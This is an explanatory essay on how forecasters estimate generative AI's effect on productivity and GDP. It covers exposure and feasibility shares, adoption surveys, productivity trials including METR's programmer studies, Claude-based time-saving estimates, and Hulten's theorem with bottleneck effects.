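Passing a test also doesn't mean a model is ready for use at work. A hospital whose nurses write care plans inside a patient-record system would have to connect the model to that system, decide who signs the plan and accept the liability for errors. In GDPval, the model receives the right files and has to produce one document, so the score doesn't account for these requirements.

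## From exposed tasks to adopted AI

A model that can write good nursing care plans saves no time until nurses use it to write them. Forecasts often merge four separate conditions: whether it is *possible* for AI to draft the plan, whether doing so is *profitable* for a given hospital, whether the hospital *adopts* AI by buying licences, and whether its nurses *use* AI on care plans. Nurses with licences may use them mostly for email, and time saved on care plans counts towards GDP only if they use AI for that task. The conditions don't always come in that order, since a nurse with a private chatbot account can use AI in a hospital that hasn't adopted it.

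The forecaster needs to multiply by the share of exposed work, measured in wages, in which people use AI. Feasibility shares and adoption rates only approximate this, because the former measure how much exposed work AI could do profitably and the latter mostly count firms or workers. Some exposure scores already account for cost. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do a good part of it at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost". A forecaster who multiplied that score by a feasibility share would account for the cost of AI twice.

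### Where the 23% comes from

The feasibility share that Acemoglu uses comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked when a firm would find it cheaper to build a vision system than to keep paying people to look at things. They worked in five steps:

1. They searched O\*NET for tasks that a vision system could do, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They reviewed 1,922 combinations of a task and a work activity by hand and kept 420.
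2. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work has to be, and got about nine answers per task.
3. They estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years, including engineers, training images, computing and regular retraining.
4. They estimated what each firm pays people for the task over the same five years. This is the number of workers times their pay and benefits times the task's share of the job.
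5. They counted a task as worth automating in a firm if the system cost less than the people.

feasibility share = pay for vision tasks that a system would do more cheaply ÷ pay for all vision tasks

Their example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Those checks cost about $14,000 a year in wages, or roughly $95,000 over five years once benefits are included and later years are discounted at 5%. The engineering for a custom system costs $1,765,000 at the start and about $243,000 a year after that, or $2.9 million over five years with the same discounting. A firm would need about 150 bakers for the savings on checking to cover the engineering cost alone.

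Most firms are too small to save money by automating vision tasks. These tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, and the ones worth automating account for 0.4%, which is 23% of the pay for vision tasks when calculated before rounding.

The engineering figure is the weakest input. Svanberg and colleagues apply it to every task, but it comes from a single project that predicted time series and did not involve images. For about 40% of the tasks, workers wanted more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the cost formula. Still, the result is fairly stable. Changing any one cost assumption never raised the share above 33%, and doubling the value of the AI's work raised it only to 30%.

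Changing the whole set-up has a much larger effect. The share would be 49% if images and computing were free and a small team did the engineering, and 88% if a single system did each task for the entire country.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, assumes firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. It estimates a lower share, about 11%. The option of partial automation should not make automation less attractive, so the drop probably comes from different cost estimates or from counting only the part of pay that AI would save.

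### From cameras to chatbots

Acemoglu applies the 23% to every kind of exposed task over ten years, but warns that this "is not an innocuous step". The tasks he counts as exposed make up 19.9% of the economy. The table shows how much of that share would remain under each vision estimate.

| Assumption about vision systems | Share worth automating | Share of the economy affected |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can automate part of a task | 11% | 2.2% |
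| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 4.6% |
| Each firm builds a bare-bones system | 49% | 9.8% |
| One system per task serves the whole country | 88% | 17.5% |

A chatbot subscription looks more like the last row than the second. The company that trains the model spreads the cost over millions of customers, who each pay a small fee per user. If a subscription costs $30 a month and a worker costs the firm $43 an hour, the subscription pays for itself by saving the worker ten minutes a week, whether the firm has five people or 5,000. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which shares some authors with the vision study, argued that after a first wave, further automation would have to wait for new business models or much cheaper AI. For language tasks, the subscription is arguably such a business model.

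Another mismatch is that Svanberg and colleagues modelled systems that replace a person at the task, whereas the 2023 rubric also counts tasks that a person still does with AI's help. The time frames also differ, because Svanberg and colleagues used costs from around 2022 and Acemoglu's forecast covers a decade. In their simulations, half of vision tasks become worth automating by 2026 if system costs fall by 50% a year, but fewer than half do by 2042 if costs fall by 10% a year.

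Svanberg and colleagues think their economic analysis will broadly apply to language models. They concede that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, and that firms already have plenty of text to train on. But they expect many firms to need fine-tuning, which is extra training on a firm's own material, for example to teach the model about its products. They leave open how many language tasks need no fine-tuning. They also doubt that shared services will spread quickly, because sellers have to persuade firms one at a time.

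The 23% feasibility share is more reasonable for tasks that need added software. Connecting a model to patient records has a large fixed cost, which a hospital may earn back but a small clinic may not. For tasks that a chatbot can speed up on its own, 23% is probably much too low. A forecaster could reasonably replace the half weight in the beta score with two feasibility shares, one for direct exposure and one for tool-dependent exposure.

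### Adoption curves

The feasibility share sets a limit but doesn't show how quickly firms will reach it. Arnon treats the limit and the speed of adoption separately in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania. He estimates that 40% of US labour income is exposed and borrows the 23% feasibility share, which leaves just under 10% of GDP. He then multiplies the eventual gain by an adoption rate that follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

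The adoption curve comes from four earlier technologies, each dated from its first mass-market product: the personal computer (1981), the internet (1995), cloud computing (2006) and the smartphone (2007). About ten years after each launch, 40% to 50% of workers were using the technology at work. Arnon applies their common pattern to AI, starting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Under this projection, AI is almost fully integrated into production within about fifteen years, and TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035.

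However, the four histories do not measure the same thing. Arnon measures adoption of computers and the internet by the share of workers who use them, cloud computing by the share of employment in firms that use it, and smartphones by the share of industries in which at least 2% of job adverts mention them, weighted by the number of adverts. He applies the combined curve to the share of profitable AI tasks, which none of the four series measures. For example, a worker who used a computer in 1991 didn't use it for every task where it would have been profitable.

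Anthropic assumes full adoption within ten years and uses no feasibility share. If AI reached only half of the tasks, its estimate of 1.8 points a year would fall to about 0.9. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 McKinsey report that put AI adoption anywhere from 4% to 55%.

### What the surveys count

Measurements of AI use in 2025 and 2026 range from 6% to 78%, depending on what they count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports newer figures from one of them, the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from a quarterly survey of workers that also measures hours.

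| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | End of 2025 | Allen |
| Firms that use AI | About 25% | Late 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Labour force in firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
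| Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |

The 18% and the 78% refer to nearly the same time. Most firms are small, and large firms employ many people. If one firm with 910 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, 10% of firms have adopted AI and they employ 91% of the workers. Allen thinks differences of this kind explain most of the gap, though the wording of the questions and who answers them may matter too.

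Gallup's 53% includes anyone who asked a chatbot to rewrite three emails last year, and the daily users could be spending two minutes a day on AI or six hours. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in February, 50% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily. Over the next six months, daily use grew by almost a quarter, while total use grew by about 6%.

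In the clerks-and-builders economy, where 26% of wages are exposed, AI saves 30% and the labour share is 0.6, the estimated TFP gain depends heavily on the choice of survey figure. Assuming that people use AI in 53% of exposed work gives a gain of 2.5%, while using the daily figure of 16% gives 0.7%. If AI covers 6.3% of all working hours, and all of those hours fall on exposed work, the gain is 1.1%. The hours figure is the closest to the quantity in the formula, but it relies on workers' recollections and does not show which tasks they used AI for.

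Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked about tasks directly. In four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they do, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helps them with. About 40% of activities had adoption rates above 20%, and none was above 70%. The highest was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%. Recording service or repair work was at zero, although it is mostly writing. (Some activities had only a few dozen responses, so a zero may just mean "rare".)

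Exposure scores explained 7% to 44% of the variation across these activities, depending on the score. Clerical work tended to have high exposure and low use. At work, 8% of receptionists and information clerks used generative AI, compared with 87% of computer and information research scientists. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may face rules on private data or have fewer technical skills, while people with more freedom in their jobs can try generative AI out.

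In their model, a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain exceeds a personal cost of adopting it. Use should therefore concentrate where the saving is large, so multiplying average use by the average saving, both taken over all exposed tasks, will tend to underestimate the total saving. Suppose two tasks take equal time. AI saves 50% of the time on one, and 60% of workers use it there. It saves 10% on the other, and 10% of workers use it there. The true saving is half of (0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%), or 15.5%. Multiplying average use (35%) by the average saving (30%) gives only 10.5%.

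Even this survey counts the workers who use AI, not the hours they use it for. If 61% of workers who read technical documents use AI for it, they may still read most of those documents themselves. The survey also leaves out activities below the top ten, and AI that runs inside other software without the worker noticing.

### What only the future can test

Researchers can already check whether AI pays for itself on a task at today's prices and whether workers use it for that task. They could replace the 23% figure with an estimate based on the cost of automating language tasks, although it would need updating as prices fall. They cannot determine where adoption will level off, because data from the early part of an S-shaped curve give very little information about its top.

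Suppose people used AI in 2% of exposed work in 2024 and 6% in 2026. A standard S-curve (a logistic curve) passes through both points whether the ceiling is 25% or 90%:

| Ceiling | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 6% | 13.4% | 24.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 16.5% | 86.1% |

The 2036 figures differ by a factor of 3.5, and so would the GDP forecasts. In 2028 the curves are only three points apart, less than the current gap between Gallup's 53% and the 45% in the quarterly survey of workers.

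Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. This may be because people only have to learn to use AI once and can then apply it to many tasks. If so, use within each task should keep growing. But people who find AI useful for many tasks may also have started earlier, in which case later adopters will use it less.

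## How much each task saves

Forecasters need to know how much time AI saves on each task it is used for. Many apply the results of a few studies of people at work to every exposed task. Anthropic instead had Claude estimate the savings from records of its own conversations. The savings are about 27% in the studies and about 80% in Claude's estimates, so the choice between them can triple a forecast.

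### Three early studies

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half got access to ChatGPT before the second task. On that task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average and people with it took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT also rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

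The 40% is an average over everyone who had access to ChatGPT. About a fifth of them didn't use it, and 10% to 20% of the comparison group did, so someone who starts using it saves more time, perhaps 16 to 18 minutes. But the tasks required no fact-checking or knowledge of a particular company, and a third of the ChatGPT group submitted ChatGPT's answer unedited. Noy and Zhang expect somewhat smaller effects in real jobs.

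The customer service figure comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 agents at a large software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggests replies during customer chats, and the economists compared agents who already had it with agents who didn't. This makes the study closer to a natural experiment than a trial. Agents with the tool resolved about 14% more problems per hour, or 15% in later versions of the paper. Chats became only about 9% shorter. The rest of the gain came from agents handling more chats at once and resolving a slightly larger share of them.

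For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to each write the same simple web server. Some had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8%. The sample was small, so the confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. The task counted as finished when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which the programmers could read in advance. The researchers did not examine the code's quality. Speed also paid unusually well, with $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

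All three studies are about early models. Most of the customer service agents who got the tool received it between November 2020 and February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. The coding experiment ran in May and June 2022. Noy and Zhang's experiment, which used GPT-3.5, ended in February 2023, three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### From two results to 27%

Acemoglu estimates the saving in labour costs on exposed tasks by averaging the writing and customer service results: (40% + 14%) ÷ 2 = 27%. Including the coding experiment would have raised the average to 37%.

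The two numbers have different units. The 40% is a cut in time per task, while the 14% is a rise in output per hour, which is equivalent to a 12% cut in time. Converting the customer service result to a cut in time barely changes the average, from 27% to 26%. Converting the writing result to output per hour instead makes a larger difference, because a 40% cut in time is a 67% rise in output per hour, which brings the average to about 40%.

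A bigger problem is that Acemoglu applies the 27% to thousands of tasks that nobody in these studies did. This assumes that AI's savings on tasks such as bookkeeping, contract review and lesson planning average halfway between its savings on writing a press release and on answering a software question. It also assumes that the workers resemble those in the studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with AI, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more problems per hour, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. If AI adds 30% to newcomers' output and nothing to anyone else's, the average gain is 15% where half the staff are new and 6% where a fifth are. Call centres have many newcomers because about 60% of agents leave each year, according to industry estimates.

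The average also depends on which studies go into it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled the research available by May 2025 and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. It found some evidence that effects are larger in experiments than in studies like the call-centre one, where researchers don't control who gets the tool. Replacing 27% with 17% would cut a forecast by more than a third.

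### Experienced programmers

The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on those projects, each taking about two hours. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When allowed AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

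The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The economists METR consulted had expected a saving of 39%, and the machine-learning experts 38%.

The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions, and the programmers already knew them well. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), two likely causes of the slowdown are that the programmers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI produced and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up. Becker and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings. They also criticise the web-server experiment because its task was unlike most programming and the AI had probably seen many similar programs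 in training.

The trial also casts doubt on surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. But people don't always err in the same direction. The programmers in the web-server experiment guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect.

### Trials reported in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

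METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it would have saved the most time. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

Newer tools also make time harder to record. A programmer can set an AI agent to work on one bug and fix another while waiting. If each bug takes an hour from start to finish, adding up the times gives two hours, although the programmer worked for one.

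*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a paper on Claude Code, reports that all the productivity studies it reviewed examined tools that complete text or hold a conversation, not agents that carry out a whole job. Forecasters have little evidence on savings from agents, which many programmers now use. METR's second trial did include agents, but it ran into the problems just described.

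Outside programming, the 2026 trials still mostly find gains, though the size varies widely. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), people who completed a set of design tasks with an AI tool saved 20% of their time. Most of the saving came from product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Professional designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant. A forecaster estimating the time saved on design work needs the designers' figure, because designers do most of that work and earn most of the wages for it.

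Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance, and it helped people with less education much more. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to study a technical subject on their own. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained from AI, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or did worse. Both trials measured performance rather than time, so a forecaster cannot put their results directly into the formula.

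### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu suspects that a 27% saving is too high for many tasks, because the early studies covered work that AI can learn easily. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between what someone does and how well it turns out. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing the cause of a persistent cough, depend on a lot of context and have no agreed measure of success.

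GPT-4 helped sort the exposed tasks into the two groups, and 73% of the exposed work came out as easy. Acemoglu keeps the 27% saving for easy tasks and assumes 7% for hard ones, a figure that he describes as a guess. The average saving becomes:

0.73 × 27% + 0.27 × 7% = 21.6%

That is a fifth lower than 27%, and it lowers his ten-year TFP estimate from 0.66% to about 0.53%.

The 7% saving on hard tasks affects the average less than the sorting of tasks into easy and hard. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the average would still be 19.7%. If the shares were reversed, with only 27% of the work easy, the average would fall to 12.4%. GPT-4 helped with the sorting, which raises the same problem as its exposure ratings, since a language model is judging which tasks suit language models.

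The division also fits the evidence poorly. Nobody has an objective measure of a good press release, yet writing tasks showed one of the largest savings. Programmers can test whether their code works, which should make programming an easy task, but the experienced programmers METR studied were slower with AI in early 2025. Acemoglu could reasonably reply that their projects were full of unwritten context and so belong with the hard tasks. But then the label depends heavily on the workplace, which a one-line task description leaves out.

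### Claude's estimates of time saved

Anthropic's figure of about 80% comes from *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025). Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated, for each one, how many hours a competent professional with the right background and tools would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude.

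saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

The median conversation showed a time saving of 84%. Most tasks fell between 50% and 95%. Compiling information from reports was near the top of that range, while checking diagnostic images saved only 20%. At the high end, users completed curriculum work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. Claude sometimes produced implausible estimates, such as years for a programming task, so Tamkin and McCrory used the median for each O\*NET task.

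To test consistency, they reworded the question about how long a task would take without AI. Claude's new answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with its original ones. To test accuracy, they had Claude estimate the time needed for 1,000 software jobs from only the title and description of each. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times programmers had recorded, compared with 0.50 for the programmers' own estimates.

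Tamkin and McCrory's description of Claude as only slightly worse than the programmers is fair for the order of the jobs but less so for their length. On a logarithmic scale, which takes the size of the differences into account, the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the programmers. Squared, these mean that Claude's estimates explain about 21% of the variation and the programmers' about 45%. When Claude got ten examples with their true times, its correlation on this scale rose slightly to 0.48, but its rank correlation fell to 0.39.

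Neither correlation shows whether the estimates are right on average. If Claude doubled every estimate, both correlations would stay the same, but the estimated savings would rise. For a task that takes a user 18 minutes with Claude, doubling the estimated time without it from 45 to 90 minutes raises the saving from 60% to 80%. Tamkin and McCrory report that Claude overestimates how long short tasks take, underestimates long ones and tends to overestimate overall, which would make the savings look too large.

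The test also covered only Claude's estimates of the time tasks take without AI. Nobody checked its estimates of the time with AI, the other half of the formula, against the time users actually spent.

### Work outside the chat

Claude's question about the user's time told it to include reviewing the answer and carrying out its suggestions elsewhere. But a transcript contains no record of what the user did after the last message, so Claude had to guess. The estimated saving is very sensitive to that guess. For a task that takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes in the chat:

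| Extra time outside the chat | Total time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 80% |
| 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 60% |
| 36 minutes | 54 minutes | 40% |
| 72 minutes | 90 minutes | 0% |

A lawyer who spends half an hour checking the citations in a draft could easily be in the third row. Some users also return to the same work in several conversations, and Claude may count a time saving for each conversation. Others give up on the answer and do the job by hand, so they lose time by using AI, but the transcript may look like a success.

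The comparison can also overstate the time saved because some of the work would not have been done without AI. A teacher who gets a new curriculum in 11 minutes might otherwise have reused last year's instead of spending 4.5 hours writing a new one. In that case the teacher has not saved 4.5 hours, though the new curriculum may well be better.

People also mostly bring Claude work that they expect it to help with. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports. Two are routine, and AI saves 80% of the time on those. The other eight depend on confidential data and long conversations with colleagues, and AI would save 10%. If the analyst uses Claude only for the routine reports, the recorded saving is 80%, while the saving across all ten would be 24%. Anthropic's forecast applies the recorded figure to every instance of the task in the economy. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this selection effect. They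 also assume no saving on tasks that don't appear in the records, which lowers their forecast.

METR's second trial provides some evidence that selection matters. In a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to go much faster with AI. Selection lowers METR's estimate because programmers withheld from the trial some of the tasks that AI helps with most, and it raises Anthropic's because Claude's records contain mostly tasks of that kind.

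### What becomes of a saved hour

The effect on GDP depends on what people do with the time they save, so even an exact measure of that time wouldn't be enough to determine the effect. Suppose a clerk writes 40 letters in a 40-hour week, and AI cuts the time per letter from 60 minutes to 45. The clerk could finish the usual letters in 30 hours.

| Use of the other ten hours | Letters | Paid hours | Letters per paid hour | Effect on GDP |
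|---|---|---|---|---|
| More letters | 53 | 40 | Up 33% | Rises, if someone wants them |
| Better letters | 40 | 40 | Unchanged | None, unless customers pay more |
| Rest at work | 40 | 40 | Unchanged | None |
| Employer cuts the clerk's hours | 40 | 30 | Up 33% | None, until the clerk finds other paid work |

Forecasts usually assume one of these outcomes without discussing it. Anthropic converts the time saved into output per hour and keeps total hours the same, as in the clerks-and-builders example, so all the saved time becomes more output. Acemoglu treats the time saved as a cut in costs, which raises GDP only if the people and money that firms no longer need are used to produce something elsewhere. Neither estimate allows for workers using some of the saved time to rest, or counts improvements in quality, so the higher marks in Noy and Zhang's experiment add nothing to the 27%.

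*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a study funded by the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half reported almost no change. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%. Korean workers seem to take much of the time saved as rest.

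Suh and Oh also asked users how much their output had changed. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. They conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job.

That may be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Someone who uses the saved time to do more of the same task would report higher output and no time saved, while someone who rests would report time saved and the same output. A mix of the two would not produce a positive correlation, even if AI had raised total output considerably. Both answers are also rough recollections, and random errors in them pull the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which suggests some were still learning to use the tools or had trouble with the question.

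Some details of the Korean survey also conflict with the early studies. Handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer with AI, whereas the American company's agents got faster at customer support. The company's tool was based on earlier customer conversations and gave suggestions during each chat, while most Korean workers probably had only a general chatbot.

The split between rest and output could change as employers learn how long the work now takes. A manager who knows that a report takes two hours instead of four can ask for two reports. Suh and Oh expect output to rise only if firms change what they reward. A forecast can account for rest by multiplying the GDP gain by the share of saved time that goes into output, so if workers take half of that time as rest, the gain is half as large.

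## From task savings to productivity and GDP

Forecasters convert savings on individual tasks into a productivity figure for a whole economy with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem works well when the savings are small. When they are as large as the 80% that Claude estimated from its own conversations, the answer also depends on how easily people can substitute one task for another, which the theorem leaves out.

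### Hulten's theorem

The original version is about industries:

TFP growth ≈ sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the industry's own productivity

The baker buys $4 worth of flour and electricity and sells the bread for $10. If the miller and the power company buy nothing from anyone else, GDP is $10. If they become 10% more efficient, they can supply the same flour and electricity with $0.40 less labour and equipment, a saving equal to 4% of GDP. The formula gives the same answer: (4 ÷ 10) × 10% = 4%.

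Acemoglu's version for tasks is simpler, because tasks don't buy from one another:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that goes to the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

The forecaster doesn't need to know how firms respond to a small saving. If flour gets slightly cheaper, a baker who was already minimising costs may change the recipe. But no change would have saved money at the old prices, so a change saves very little at the new ones, and nearly all of the gain is the direct saving on flour.

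This reasoning fails if the change is large, because a much lower price can make a completely different way of working worthwhile. It also requires competitive markets, in which prices reflect costs. If a company charges $10 for a pill that costs $2 to make, buyers value one more pill at far more than the resources it uses, so moving workers into pill-making raises output even if nobody becomes more efficient. Spending shares are then the wrong weights. The reasoning also assumes that the rest of the economy's technology, including the list of tasks, stays the same and that people whose time AI frees find other work.

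### Acemoglu's estimate, line by line

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to get his estimate. In a second version, he changes only the saving, to allow for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

| Input | Main estimate | Running product | With hard tasks | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wages in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of that work where AI would pay | 23% | 4.6% | 23% | 4.6% |
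| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 1.24% | 21.6% | 0.99% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.535 | 0.53% |

The 19.9% is based on GPT-4's ratings of how much of each task AI could automate. The 23% comes from the study of computer vision, and the 27% from the writing and customer service studies. Multiplying by the labour share, which is an average across industries, converts a 27% cut in labour costs into a 14.4% cut in total costs, since AI doesn't change the cost of buildings and equipment.

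Acemoglu presents 0.66% as an upper bound. Including the coding experiment in the average saving raises it to about 0.9%. Other figures in circulation come from an earlier draft, which gave 0.71%, or less than 0.55% after accounting for hard tasks. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still reported roughly 0.55% in June 2026. All of these figures are ten-year totals, although readers sometimes mistake them for annual rates.

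### From TFP to GDP

If firms invest until capital has grown as fast as output, as in the clerks-and-builders example, then:

GDP growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital's share)

With a capital share of 0.43, the 0.66% productivity gain becomes a GDP gain of 0.66 ÷ 0.57 = 1.16%. The estimate with hard tasks becomes about 0.9%. If firms instead invest as much as they did after earlier waves of automation, Acemoglu estimates that GDP rises by up to 1.56%.

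Only part of the extra GDP makes people better off. Of the 1.16%, 0.66 points are output that the economy gets from the same inputs, and the other 0.5 points come from extra capital. Suppose that the country's capital is worth three years of GDP. Raising it by 1.16% then costs about 3.5% of one year's GDP, which people could otherwise have consumed. In return they get 0.5% of GDP a year, and part of that goes on replacing equipment as it wears out. If markets work well, the rest roughly compensates people for waiting, so they end up about as well off as if they had not invested. Acemoglu concludes that the extra capital raises GDP without adding to welfare, and points out that any growth in AI's energy use would do the same. The 0.66% is therefore the better guide to how much people will gain.

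### When the savings are large

Suppose an analyst spends eight hours on a report, four interviewing clients and four drawing charts, and AI makes the charts ten times faster.

If every report needs the same interviews and the same charts, the analyst still spends four hours on interviews but now spends 24 minutes on charts. A report takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, so the analyst produces 1.8 times as many in the same time. Economists call this case *fixed proportions*. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is zero here.

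Now suppose that more charts can partly make up for fewer interviews. In the standard formula, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, the analyst still spends half the time on each task, and so produces ten times as many charts and the same number of interviews. Total output rises 3.2-fold (10 to the power of one half). With an elasticity of one half, it rises 2.3-fold.

The two cases correspond to two ways of adding up savings across tasks:

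- Fixed proportions: add up (share of time × fraction saved). Output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − total).
- Standard formula: add up (share of time × logarithm of the speed-up). The total is the logarithm of the rise in output.

Forecasters who quote Hulten's theorem may use either method, or may report the gain as the sum of the fractions saved. The table shows each method's result when AI speeds up half of the work.

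| Time saved on the AI half | Sum of fractions saved | Rise in output, fixed proportions | Rise in output, standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 27% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 124% |
| 90% (ten times faster) | 45% | 82% | 216% |

The choice of formula hardly matters at the 27% saving that Acemoglu uses. His four inputs give 0.67% with fixed proportions and 0.77% with the standard formula. If the saving is 80% and the other inputs are unchanged, the results are 2.0% and 4.0%. A reader comparing two forecasts could easily mistake this twofold difference, which comes only from the formula, for a disagreement about what AI can do.

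The same problem explains why the inputs in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* could give either 20% or 7%. The logarithm gives about 11%.

The right elasticity depends on the tasks. A surgeon can't make up for a missing anaesthetic by writing better notes. Substitution is easier across a whole economy, because customers can buy more of whatever has become cheaper, but they still need housing and medical care.

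### Bottlenecks

Well before language models, economists had evidence that the theorem misses large effects. *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, a 2017 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that oil prices rose rapidly before almost every US recession, although the oil sector seems too small to matter that much. If spending on oil equals 3% of GDP and the supply falls by 10%, Hulten's formula predicts a loss of 0.3% of output. But drivers and factories can't easily do without oil, so its price rises sharply, its share of spending grows, and each further barrel lost reduces output by more than the last.

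Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to cover such changes in the shares. Their correction almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

The correction works in the other direction for improvements. When people need two things together and one gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, so further improvements to it add less to output. Charts fell from 50% of the analyst's working day to 9%, so another tenfold speed-up in charts would raise output by only 9%.

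Over decades, this can hold back a whole economy. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, and the average rate of improvement falls because the slow industries count for more. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may be limited by essential things that are hard to improve, however good people become at everything else. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that each of us has access to 100 million times more computer transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

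Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, modeled past automation in key US industries and used the model to project future growth. They found that machines have improved faster than workers by at least five percentage points a year, so the main benefit of automating a task is replacing a slowly improving worker with a rapidly improving machine. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, and growth speeds up very slowly even after machines do most tasks. The paper is a draft, and its numbers will change, according to its title page.

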